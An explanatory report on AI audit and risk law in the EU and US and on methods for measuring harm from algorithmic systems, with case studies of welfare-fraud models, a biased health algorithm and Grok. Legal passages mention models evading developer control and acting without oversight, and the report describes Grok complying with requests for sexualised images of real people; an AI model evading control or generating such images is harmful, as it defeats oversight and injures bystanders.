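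Article 37 also requires the platform to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets its duties under the Act, including its duty under Article 35 to reduce the risks it finds through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative. The platform must publish the report, though it may remove confidential information.

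The first reports appeared in late 2024. For Article 34, the auditors mostly checked whether each platform had assessed the listed risks, used a documented method and involved the right people. They did not estimate how many people the service had harmed.

The word "effective" in Article 35 seems to require more, because a measure that helps nobody isn't effective. But the Act sets no level of harm at which a platform fails, and auditors have relied heavily on benchmarks that the platforms supplied. Suppose a video platform identifies eating disorders among teenagers as a risk and changes its recommendations. An auditor could confirm the change and accept the platform's own benchmark for success, such as fewer views of certain videos, without anyone finding out whether fewer teenagers became ill.

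Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. They understandably didn't want to prejudge a legal case, but as a result readers learn least from the audit about the matters the regulator already had suspicions about.

### Assessment duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act relies more on companies' own assessments than on independent audits. Under Article 27, certain deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how, how often and for how long they will use it, and identify the people and groups it is likely to affect and the specific harms those people may suffer. They must also set out the arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. Deployers then notify a supervisory authority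 of the results.

Article 27's question about affected third parties is much more direct than any in Local Law 144. But the article sets no limit on the harm a deployer may predict, whereas Canada's questionnaire for federal systems at least converts the answers into a score.

The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The retail chain is therefore exempt, even though the Act treats hiring tools as high-risk. The software firm that developed the tool must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it checks its own compliance.

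These rules do not apply yet. Amendments made in 2026 moved the start date of the rules for uses such as hiring and credit, including the Article 27 duty, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts now start on 2 August 2028.

Rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

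- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The developer writes a framework that states how much of each risk it will accept, and usually also has to let independent evaluators test the model. It must also consider whether the model poses other systemic risks, such as risks to the environment, privacy and non-discrimination.

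A signatory must therefore always assess cyberattacks, but it has to assess environmental harm in depth only if it identifies that harm as a systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to a model's advanced capabilities. Electricity and water use fit this definition poorly because they come from building and running the model, not from its capabilities. The Act also requires developers to document a general-purpose model's known or estimated energy consumption, and providers of high-risk systems to report incidents that cause serious environmental harm. Neither provision requires an auditor to judge whether the damage is acceptable.

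### Catastrophic risk in three American states

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of frontier models, which their laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law, the first of the three, requires these large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

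A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
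- evading the control of its developer or user

The law covers harm to anyone, including third parties. Most victims of a chemical attack, for example, would probably be people who had never used the model. The law limits which harms it covers by their size, suddenness and cause, as these hypothetical cases illustrate.

| Foreseeable harm | Does the risk count? |
|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a nerve agent, which kills 60 passers-by | Yes |
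| A model helps with three separate attacks, each of which kills 40 people | No, because no single incident is large enough |
| A model acting without oversight steals $800 million | No, because the loss is below $1 billion |
| A chatbot's mistaken advice about doses kills 60 patients | Probably not, because a mistake of this kind is none of the three types of conduct |
| A hiring tool wrongly rejects 200 people a month | No |
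| A data centre uses so much water that a town's wells run dry | No |

California's law also excludes harm from information that is available in substantially similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model. This makes sense if the aim is to isolate what the model added, but it could be hard to apply when a model collects scattered public facts and explains them to someone who could not have put them together alone.

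The duty to report incidents covers some smaller harms. If a developer loses control of a model and this injures one person, the developer must tell the state within 15 days. Members of the public can also report such incidents. Officials must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law, but according to AGORA, officials must publish anonymised totals each year from 2027.

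New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's note, reports that the 2026 amendment brought the two laws closer and delayed enforcement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027.

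The New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, adds that a fall in the value of shares isn't property damage. If a rogue model's cyberattack destroyed $200 million of equipment and cut the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count towards the threshold. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but the Act gives injured people no right to sue over a violation. Developers can still argue that another person or factor caused the harm.

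Legislators had reasons to keep the scope narrow. California's legislature said in its findings that it wanted to address the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. These Acts also apply alongside other laws, and New York's version states that its duties add to existing ones. Employment law still forbids discrimination and environmental law still limits pollution, although prohibiting a harm doesn't oblige anyone to look for it.

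### What Illinois auditors will check

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's Act requires an independent audit. Illinois became the first state to require one for frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines catastrophic risk the same way SB 53 does.

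From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow its own framework, issue a transparency report with each new frontier model, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

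The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its cybersecurity. The Act doesn't set the thresholds itself. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that answers more than 20% of the questions in a test of weapons knowledge, while a competitor sets its limit at 60%. Both then release models that score 40%. Only the first developer has broken its framework, though the two models pose much the same danger to the public.

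A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In New York, a developer can be fined for not following its framework, so every precise promise adds to its legal exposure, and a cautious lawyer might well advise making fewer of them.

There is a fair case for letting developers set their own limits for now. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that measure what assessors want are notoriously difficult to build, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. A threshold written into law today might measure the wrong thing. When developers publish their own limits, outsiders can at least compare them, and the auditor can reveal that a developer ignored a promise the public was relying on.

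The rule on misleading statements may also lead the auditor to examine more than paperwork. If a developer tells the public that its model cannot help with a biological attack, checking that statement could require evidence about the model itself. But the Act protects statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so an auditor might interpret the task narrowly and ask only what the developer knew.

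The duty to report serious incidents is in Section 15, outside the section that the auditor must audit. The auditor will check whether the framework describes how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, but the Act doesn't expressly require an audit of whether the developer reported them on time. This looks like an oversight, because under another part of the Act, a federal law would need to include audits of incident reporting to count as equivalent.

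The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. These will show whether the developer substantially complied, but not necessarily whether its limits were adequate, and they won't cover harms that fall short of a catastrophe.

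### California's rules for auditors

California has since begun to regulate auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, reports that the governor signed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 creates a system for designating independent verification organisations, auditors that the state recognises as having expertise in AI risk. AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors.

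Both laws define a "covered AI audit" as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the definition in an earlier version of the bill referred to whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The change shifts the audit's focus from the system to the company's procedures, which can all be in order even if a hiring tool rejects people unfairly.

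The final law does not list any harms that an auditor must examine. An early version of the bill would have required certifying bodies to explain how they would deal with cyberattacks, weapons, malign persuasion and models that act autonomously or escape. The scope of a California audit will now depend on which state law the company wants to comply with. For example, an audit might cover controls against discrimination if the company wants to comply with employment law, and would cover the framework for catastrophic risk under SB 53.

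Affected communities have only a modest role in writing the rules. By 2028, a state agency must develop the criteria for designating verification organisations, consulting "as appropriate" with any of a list of groups that includes labour, consumer and civil society organisations. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the law does not reserve a place for people harmed by AI systems.

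The legislature did protect such people in one respect. The first version of the bill would have let a developer whose model had been certified use the certificate as a defence against a claim for injury or property damage, so an audit that never examined the claimant's kind of injury might have helped to defeat the claim. A later version would have had courts presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

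From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 prohibits unregistered auditors from selling or conducting covered audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor's report must state the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any matters within the scope that the auditor didn't assess. This would help an outsider find out whether an audit had covered local water use or wrongful rejection. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. The public register contains the auditor's qualifications, services and methods.

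These laws could matter more if California later makes audits compulsory. MLex (2026) quotes an analyst from the Future of Privacy Forum who expects further requirements and calls 2027 "the year of the AI audit". Virginia is at an earlier stage, where legislators have ordered a study of how the state might license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

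### Federal drafts and liability to third parties

Congress has not passed a comparable law, but several drafts would change developers' obligations to outsiders. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026).

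Other proposals overlap with it. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would lower the barriers to lawsuits by third parties against the companies that develop AI, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a plan for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would put the development and deployment of frontier AI under federal oversight.

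*Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would require independent audits of frontier developers and override certain state AI laws. If Congress passed a similar law, the federal definition of the harms auditors must examine could matter more than the definitions in state laws.

A liability law makes some harm to strangers a financial risk for the developer, but unlike an audit law, it doesn't specify what an auditor must examine. If one company's AI agent mistakenly deleted another company's files, for example, the SAFE AI Act might let the second company recover its losses from the developer. An auditor concerned only with the developer's finances would therefore have a reason to check how often its agents damage other people's property. The incentive would be weaker for deepfakes, because the image generator does exactly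 what its user intends, and there would be almost no incentive to examine the water a data centre uses in normal operation.

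## Measuring harm to individuals

New York City's impact ratio compares groups of applicants. It doesn't show whether any particular applicant is worse off because an employer uses the tool. To judge that, an auditor needs a baseline to compare with what happened to that person.

### Four baselines for one fraud model

Suppose a city uses a model to pick out welfare applications that may contain fraud or serious mistakes. It receives 10,000 applications a year, of which 9,500 are correct. The model flags 950 of the correct ones, a false positive rate of 10%. An investigator then asks each of these applicants for bank statements and holds back payment until the check is over. (The numbers are invented.)

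| Baseline | What happens to the 9,500 people with correct applications | The model by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No system | The city pays without checking and investigates nobody | 950 more people investigated |
| Earlier human process | Caseworkers flag 1,425 of them, or 15% | 475 fewer people investigated |
| Best feasible alternative | The city first writes to applicants about apparent mistakes, then investigates 300 of them | 650 more people investigated |
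| Entitlement | The city pays everyone within eight weeks, as the law requires | 350 people paid late |

The last row assumes that 600 of the 950 investigations end before the deadline. The model makes the same errors in every row, but it is an improvement in the second row and harmful in the other three.

A city that wants to defend the model will compare it with the caseworkers. That comparison is reasonable for deciding whether to replace them, but the worse they were, the better the model looks. Comparing totals also obscures harm to some people. Suppose the model and the caseworkers would both flag the same 650 correct applications, the model alone another 300, and the caseworkers alone another 775. Switching to the model reduces the total by 475, but 300 people face an investigation that they would have escaped under the caseworkers.

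The other baselines also have problems. Paying without checks would mean paying on the 500 incorrect applications too, which few cities would consider. The no-system baseline works better for an image generator, because nobody needs a fake nude picture of a classmate. Comparing the system with the best alternative can reveal avoidable harm, but someone has to show that the alternative would work and what it would cost. Entitlement is a clear baseline where the law guarantees a specific benefit. It is less useful in hiring, where applicants have a right to fair treatment but not to the job.

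An auditor should therefore choose the baseline before seeing the results, and preferably report results against more than one. The earlier process and the best alternative are the most relevant baselines for deciding whether to keep the model. What a person was entitled to is usually a better baseline for deciding whether to compensate them, because someone paid three months late still went without money they were owed, even if caseworkers used to take longer.

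### Linking decisions to outcomes

An auditor who can see a system's records can compare its decisions with what later happened to people. This takes four steps:

1. Obtain the score or decision for each person, and if possible the data behind it.
2. Choose an outcome that matters to the person, such as their health or whether their application was in fact correct.
3. Link the two sets of records person by person.
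4. Compare people with the same score, or count the errors in each group, and estimate whom the baseline would have treated differently.

The classic example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The patients neither bought nor operated the software. The researchers obtained the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and linked them to diagnoses, laboratory tests and insurance claims.

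Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the software automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

This happened because the developer trained the software to predict what patients would cost, although the goal was to find those with the greatest need for care. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of these predictions would have found little wrong.

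To estimate the effect on patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure is often quoted, but the simulation relied on patients' health as doctors later recorded it, which was not available at the time of selection. They also trained new models on the hospital's data. The high-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted costs and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic conditions. This second comparison is closer to the best feasible alternative, and the gap is still large.

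Neither figure measures how much patients' health suffered. To estimate that, an auditor would also need to know how much the programme helps the people who join it and which patients were finally enrolled, because doctors could enrol patients whom the software had ranked lower. Doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers, reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the team on a better target.

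### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's trial of the Smart Check model shows what an audit of records can reveal when an organisation cooperates. The model scored welfare applications on 15 characteristics, excluding gender and nationality, and sent high-scoring applications to investigators. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology of a journalistic investigation, sets out several ways to count the first version's errors.

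| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of correct applicants wrongly flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were correct | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. If the groups really differ in how often their applications contain errors, an imperfect model generally can't equalise all these measures at once. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly.

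Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants, while the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data until the model's gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost disappeared.

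The improvement didn't last. In a 2023 live pilot of nearly 1,600 applications, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, without being noticeably better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city stopped the pilot that November. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off score was probably too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

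Stopping the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, found this hard to accept and called it "a bit like no decision". The city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients, had opposed the model from early on but also considered the existing process discriminatory. Berkers in effect used the earlier process as the baseline, while the council's position is easier to understand if the baseline is what applicants were entitled to.

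It is unclear how well the pilot could compare the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers, leaving the city without a direct comparison. If the second account is right, the city could compare the pilot's results with earlier ones but could not identify the people whom the model flagged and a caseworker would have let through.

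### What records can't show

The main obstacle is access to information. Auditors with no contract with the organisation typically struggle to get what they need (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024, *AI auditing*). In Rotterdam, which had a similar fraud model, officials sent reporters key information by accident (Feathers, 2023, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*). Amsterdam handed over its code and documents on request, but data protection law prevented it from sharing records about individuals, so city staff ran the reporters' tests and returned the totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the reporters had to trust the figures, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

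Records are also incomplete, because an organisation usually learns whether an application was correct only if someone investigates it. Amsterdam treated an unflagged application as correct if caseworkers agreed that it needed no investigation, so an incorrect application that both the system and the caseworkers missed would count as correct. By the time there are enough outcomes to use this method, the people in the records have already been through the investigation or missed the treatment.

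### Testing with matched profiles

An outsider without records can still test a system by giving it artificial cases. The auditor writes two profiles that differ in one respect, submits both and compares the results, then repeats this with many pairs. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe the method in a 2020 article, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. In the article's example, two patient profiles differ only in the patient's name. One name is common among Americans of Chinese descent and the other among Americans of African descent. If health professionals recommend the same treatment for both, the name itself isn't a source of bias.

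An auditor might test the retail chain's hiring tool by submitting 500 pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a two-year gap in employment. Suppose the tool gives both applications the same result in 420 pairs, passes only the one without the gap in 60, and passes only the one with the gap in 20. If the gap made no difference, the 80 pairs with different results should divide roughly evenly, so 60 to 20 is strong evidence that the gap matters. It lowers the chance of passing by 8 percentage points (40 ÷ 500).

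The auditor needs only a way to submit applications and see the answers, though this may breach the chain's terms of use. But an outsider can't easily invent an applicant for a welfare model that looks up people's past benefits in official records. An auditor with a copy of the model can, and the reporters in Amsterdam used their copy to see how it would score a hypothetical applicant.

Matched profiles can prove that a characteristic matters, but they can't show how many real people it has hurt. They can also miss discrimination altogether. Kusner and Loftus warn that few aspects of a complex concept can be changed as easily as a name, so experiments may underestimate the effect. Race was not an input to the health-care software, for example, so two profiles with identical medical bills and different races would have received identical scores, and an auditor would have found no bias. The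 harm arose earlier, when patients with the same illnesses ran up different bills.

The auditor thus assumes that everything held equal is a fair reason for different treatment. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* discusses a similar problem in mortgage lending. Lenders regard credit scores as a legitimate factor. But the scores have long counted mortgage payments, while only some versions count rent, and only since 2014. That favours homeowners, and past discrimination affected who became a homeowner. A test that compares applicants with the same credit score would miss this disadvantage.

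### Sampling outputs to count bystanders

People depicted in deepfakes don't appear in a company's records the way applicants or patients do. To estimate how many deepfake images a system makes, an auditor can take a random sample of its output, classify each item by a written definition, and multiply the share that are deepfakes by the total number of items. The auditor needs a way to draw the sample fairly and a reliable count of the total.

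Researchers used this method on Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. For the New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, had two AI models examine 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, classified a random sample of 20,000 images. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports on a separate 20,000 images from slightly earlier.

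| Estimate | Period | What counted | Share of images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | No estimate |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

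Chance explains very little of the difference between these figures. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH counted 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, 101 of them likely to show children. The 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images either way on a total of three million. The estimate for children, 23,338 images, is less certain because it is based on only 101 cases in the sample, and its range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. These margins assume that the sample was random and that the CCDH classified every image correctly.

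Differing definitions explain much more of the gap between the estimates. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, almost two million of the CCDH's three million images showed women. That is about 43% of Grok's output, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found. Conger and colleagues also had to assume that the images they analysed, from 1 to 7 January, were typical of the whole nine days.

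The number of images that harmed someone is harder to establish. The CCDH counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear but did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell whether an image showed a real person, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether the person had agreed. The OECD's incident monitor entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) nevertheless describes all three million images as non-consensual, which the sample cannot support.

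### A stricter count of Grok's images

A later study came closer to measuring consent. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and could analyse 50,041 in which it had made an image. They counted a conversation only if the user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of those analysed. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and leaving those out lowers the share to 2.94%.

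The range of 2.94% to 3.05% reflects two ways of treating consent. Sampling error adds about 0.15 percentage points of uncertainty either way, and probably more, because nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. The researchers could no longer retrieve the images from 1,436 other conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. If all of those conversations had been abusive, the rate would be 5.8%. The researchers also checked only 100 of the 47,398 conversations that the model had not flagged. If 1% of the unflagged conversations were abusive, they missed about 470 cases.

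The abuse figures of 65% in January and 3% in March can't be compared directly, because the later study used a much narrower definition, counted conversations instead of images, and began after X had restricted the feature. AI Forensics offers better evidence of a fall. It used one measure throughout, the share of images showing people in minimal attire, which dropped from about half to below 10% by mid-January. Fontana and colleagues still found abusive requests throughout their study period, despite the restrictions.

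All these studies count images or conversations rather than victims. A million images could show a million women once each or 10,000 women a hundred times each. Fontana and colleagues classed 22.7% of the people targeted as private individuals, but their model assigned the right public role in only 52% of the cases they checked. Identifying everyone depicted would give a better count of victims but would intrude on their privacy again.

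The samples also leave out images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. X turned down the team's request under the Digital Services Act for data on public posts, so the team collected the data through ten of its own accounts, probably against X's rules. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

### Why accuracy is not a measure of harm

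An error rate gives every mistake the same weight. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives the example of a payments company that blocks suspicious transactions. A false alarm freezes an honest customer's account, while a missed fraud costs the company money and leaves honest customers unaffected. If the company accepts more false alarms to catch more fraud, its total errors can fall even as more honest customers have their accounts frozen.

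Two groups can also have equal error rates but suffer unequal consequences. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 50 out of 1,000 applicants for income support in each group. People in one group can produce the missing documents in a week, while those in the other have to write to an office abroad and wait six weeks. The error rate is 5% in both groups, but the first loses 50 weeks of support and the second loses 300. The same delay is also much worse for someone with no savings. To measure these differences, an auditor has to find out what happened to people after the error, including any debts and missed rent.

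Harm to people who are missing from the data is even harder to measure. Everyone in the health-care study had insurance, so it could not show how uninsured people fared. The study also relied on diagnoses to measure illness, and people who rarely see a doctor may not have been diagnosed. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. The fraud model's errors cannot include these people, however much welfare they miss out on.

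A system can look more accurate because it has driven people away. Imagine 1,000 applicants who all filled in their forms correctly. The model wrongly flags half of the 100 who have complicated living arrangements and 5% of the other 900, for a total of 95 people, or 9.5%. If the 100 hear about the errors and stop applying, the error rate drops to 5%, but they all go without money they are owed.

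To find them, the auditor has to look outside the system's records, for example by comparing applications with a survey of low-income households or by asking people directly. Birhane and colleagues describe discovering harms as the first stage of an audit, before anyone chooses a standard or a metric, and list reports from the affected population as one source. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council's objections led the city to drop some variables from the model, including age, well before the pilot produced any error rates.

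## Measuring harm to groups and communities

Some harms fall on a whole community, as when through traffic fills a street or fewer children learn a language each year. Auditors have no file to check for these harms, as they would for a welfare applicant. To measure them, an auditor has to decide what a group can lose, then gather evidence about people whom a company's own tests usually leave out.

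### When a group loses more than its members do

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021), a legal analysis of harm from AI, treats harm to a collective as the sum of the harms to its members. If a facial recognition system discriminates against people of colour, the harms to each of them add up to a collective harm. The paper also describes societal harm, which damages an interest that everyone shares. Even people the system never scans have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

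This scheme does not clearly cover a group smaller than society that loses something its members can only have together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* distinguishes a mere collection of individuals, such as the people at a bus stop, from a group that remains the same as members come and go, such as a football club or a nation. Several philosophers argue that a lasting group can have interests beyond the sum of its members' interests. Adina Preda holds that only organised groups with a way of taking decisions can have rights, which would exclude a language community. But a group without rights of its own may still be worse off.

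For an audit, group harm can mean damage that people suffer as members of a group, either individually or in something they share. A rough test for shared harm is whether the group has lost anything beyond the sum of its members' individual losses.

When a navigation app sends rush-hour traffic through a neighbourhood, most of the harm is the total of what individual households lose in sleep, time and perhaps home value. But if children stop playing outside and neighbours stop meeting, the residents also lose a community that none of them owned individually. Full compensation can make up for the individual losses of a household that moves away, but its departure weakens the community further.

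Measuring only the harm to individuals can miss harm to a language community. Suppose 50,000 people speak a minority language, and the voice assistants in local shops and clinics understand only the national one. All the speakers are bilingual, so switching barely inconveniences them. But over time they use their own language less, and parents see less reason to teach it. Adding up the speakers' inconvenience would give a total near zero even though the language was dying out.

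Harm to a profession can include both losses to its individual members and a loss to the group as a whole. If translators lose work to AI, their total lost income is the sum of what each of them loses. If agencies also stop hiring beginners, the skill may disappear even if every working translator keeps a job until retirement.

A sceptic could argue, perhaps rightly, that these losses are all eventually losses to individuals, such as a child who can't talk to a grandparent or a client who can't find a translator. But no auditor can follow everyone affected, some of whom are not yet born. It is more practical to measure the group directly, for example by the share of children who learn the language or the number of trainees who enter the profession.

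### Why product tests miss spillovers

Companies often test a product change with a randomised experiment, known as an A/B test. They give the new version to a random half of users, leave the other half with the old one and compare the results. The comparison is sound only if one person's outcome doesn't depend on which version other people have. Spillovers, which are effects on people not directly exposed to the system, break this condition.

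Suppose a booking site tests a higher fee on half of its listings. A guest who would have booked one of those listings books a cheaper one from the other half instead. The first half loses a booking and the second gains one, so the test shows a gap of two bookings, although the total hasn't changed.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured this error on Airbnb. They sorted listings into clusters that tend to attract the same guests. In a quarter of the clusters, they assigned higher or lower fees listing by listing, as an ordinary test would. In the rest, they assigned one fee policy to each cluster, so that fewer guests would switch between listings with different policies. They estimated that spillovers accounted for 32.6% of the effect on bookings that the ordinary test found. A second experiment, on the prices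 that Airbnb suggests to hosts, gave a higher estimate of 54%, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance.

The hosts in these experiments were all on the platform, so Airbnb had their data, but people who live next door to the listings were not part of the test. Randomising by cluster makes the comparison between hosts more accurate, but Airbnb can't measure the effect on neighbours' rent or sleep from booking data.

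### The provider's gain and society's gain

Imagine that a navigation app starts sending drivers through side streets. The company tests the new version and finds that its users arrive three minutes sooner. (The numbers are invented.)

| | People | Change for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the new version | 1,000 | 3 minutes saved | 3,000 minutes saved |
| Everyone else affected | 400 | 10 minutes lost | 4,000 minutes lost |
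| Total | 1,400 | | 1,000 minutes lost |

The 400 others are bus passengers, residents and drivers without the app. The test doesn't include them, so the company sees a gain where there is an overall loss. This can happen even if the users are no more selfish than most people. According to the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), drivers in standard traffic models will change route to save a minute even if this delays other people by an hour in total.

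The result depends heavily on how many other people the auditor finds. If there were 300, the gains and losses would cancel out, and if there were 200, society would gain 1,000 minutes. A count of minutes also leaves out part of the harm. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists noise, pollution, danger outside schools, slower access to hospitals, and road repairs that residents and local authorities pay for.

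Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, describe this problem with two utility functions. The provider's utility, U, measures the system's value to the provider at given settings. The social utility, B, measures its value to people and the environment. A provider doesn't know B exactly, so even a well-meaning one must rely on an estimate, B̂. If B is the total minutes saved by everyone affected, the navigation company's estimate is +3,000 because it counts only users, but the true figure is −1,000.

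Let θ* be the settings the provider chooses using its estimate, and θ° the settings it would choose if it knew B. Kulynych and colleagues define the externality as the difference in social utility:

ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

If the best alternative is to keep the old version, which changes nobody's journey, B(θ°) is 0 and ΔB is −1,000 minutes. For one class of functions, the loss has been shown to grow roughly with the square of a small error in the estimate, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

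The provider can misjudge what its users need, or it can leave non-users out entirely. More research on users would correct only the first mistake. Even a perfect estimate of people's needs might not help if the provider has no incentive to act on it, or if the system's purpose is itself harmful. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of a surveillance system that treats people of all skin colours equally but still deprives everyone of privacy. They also accept that no function can capture everything people need.

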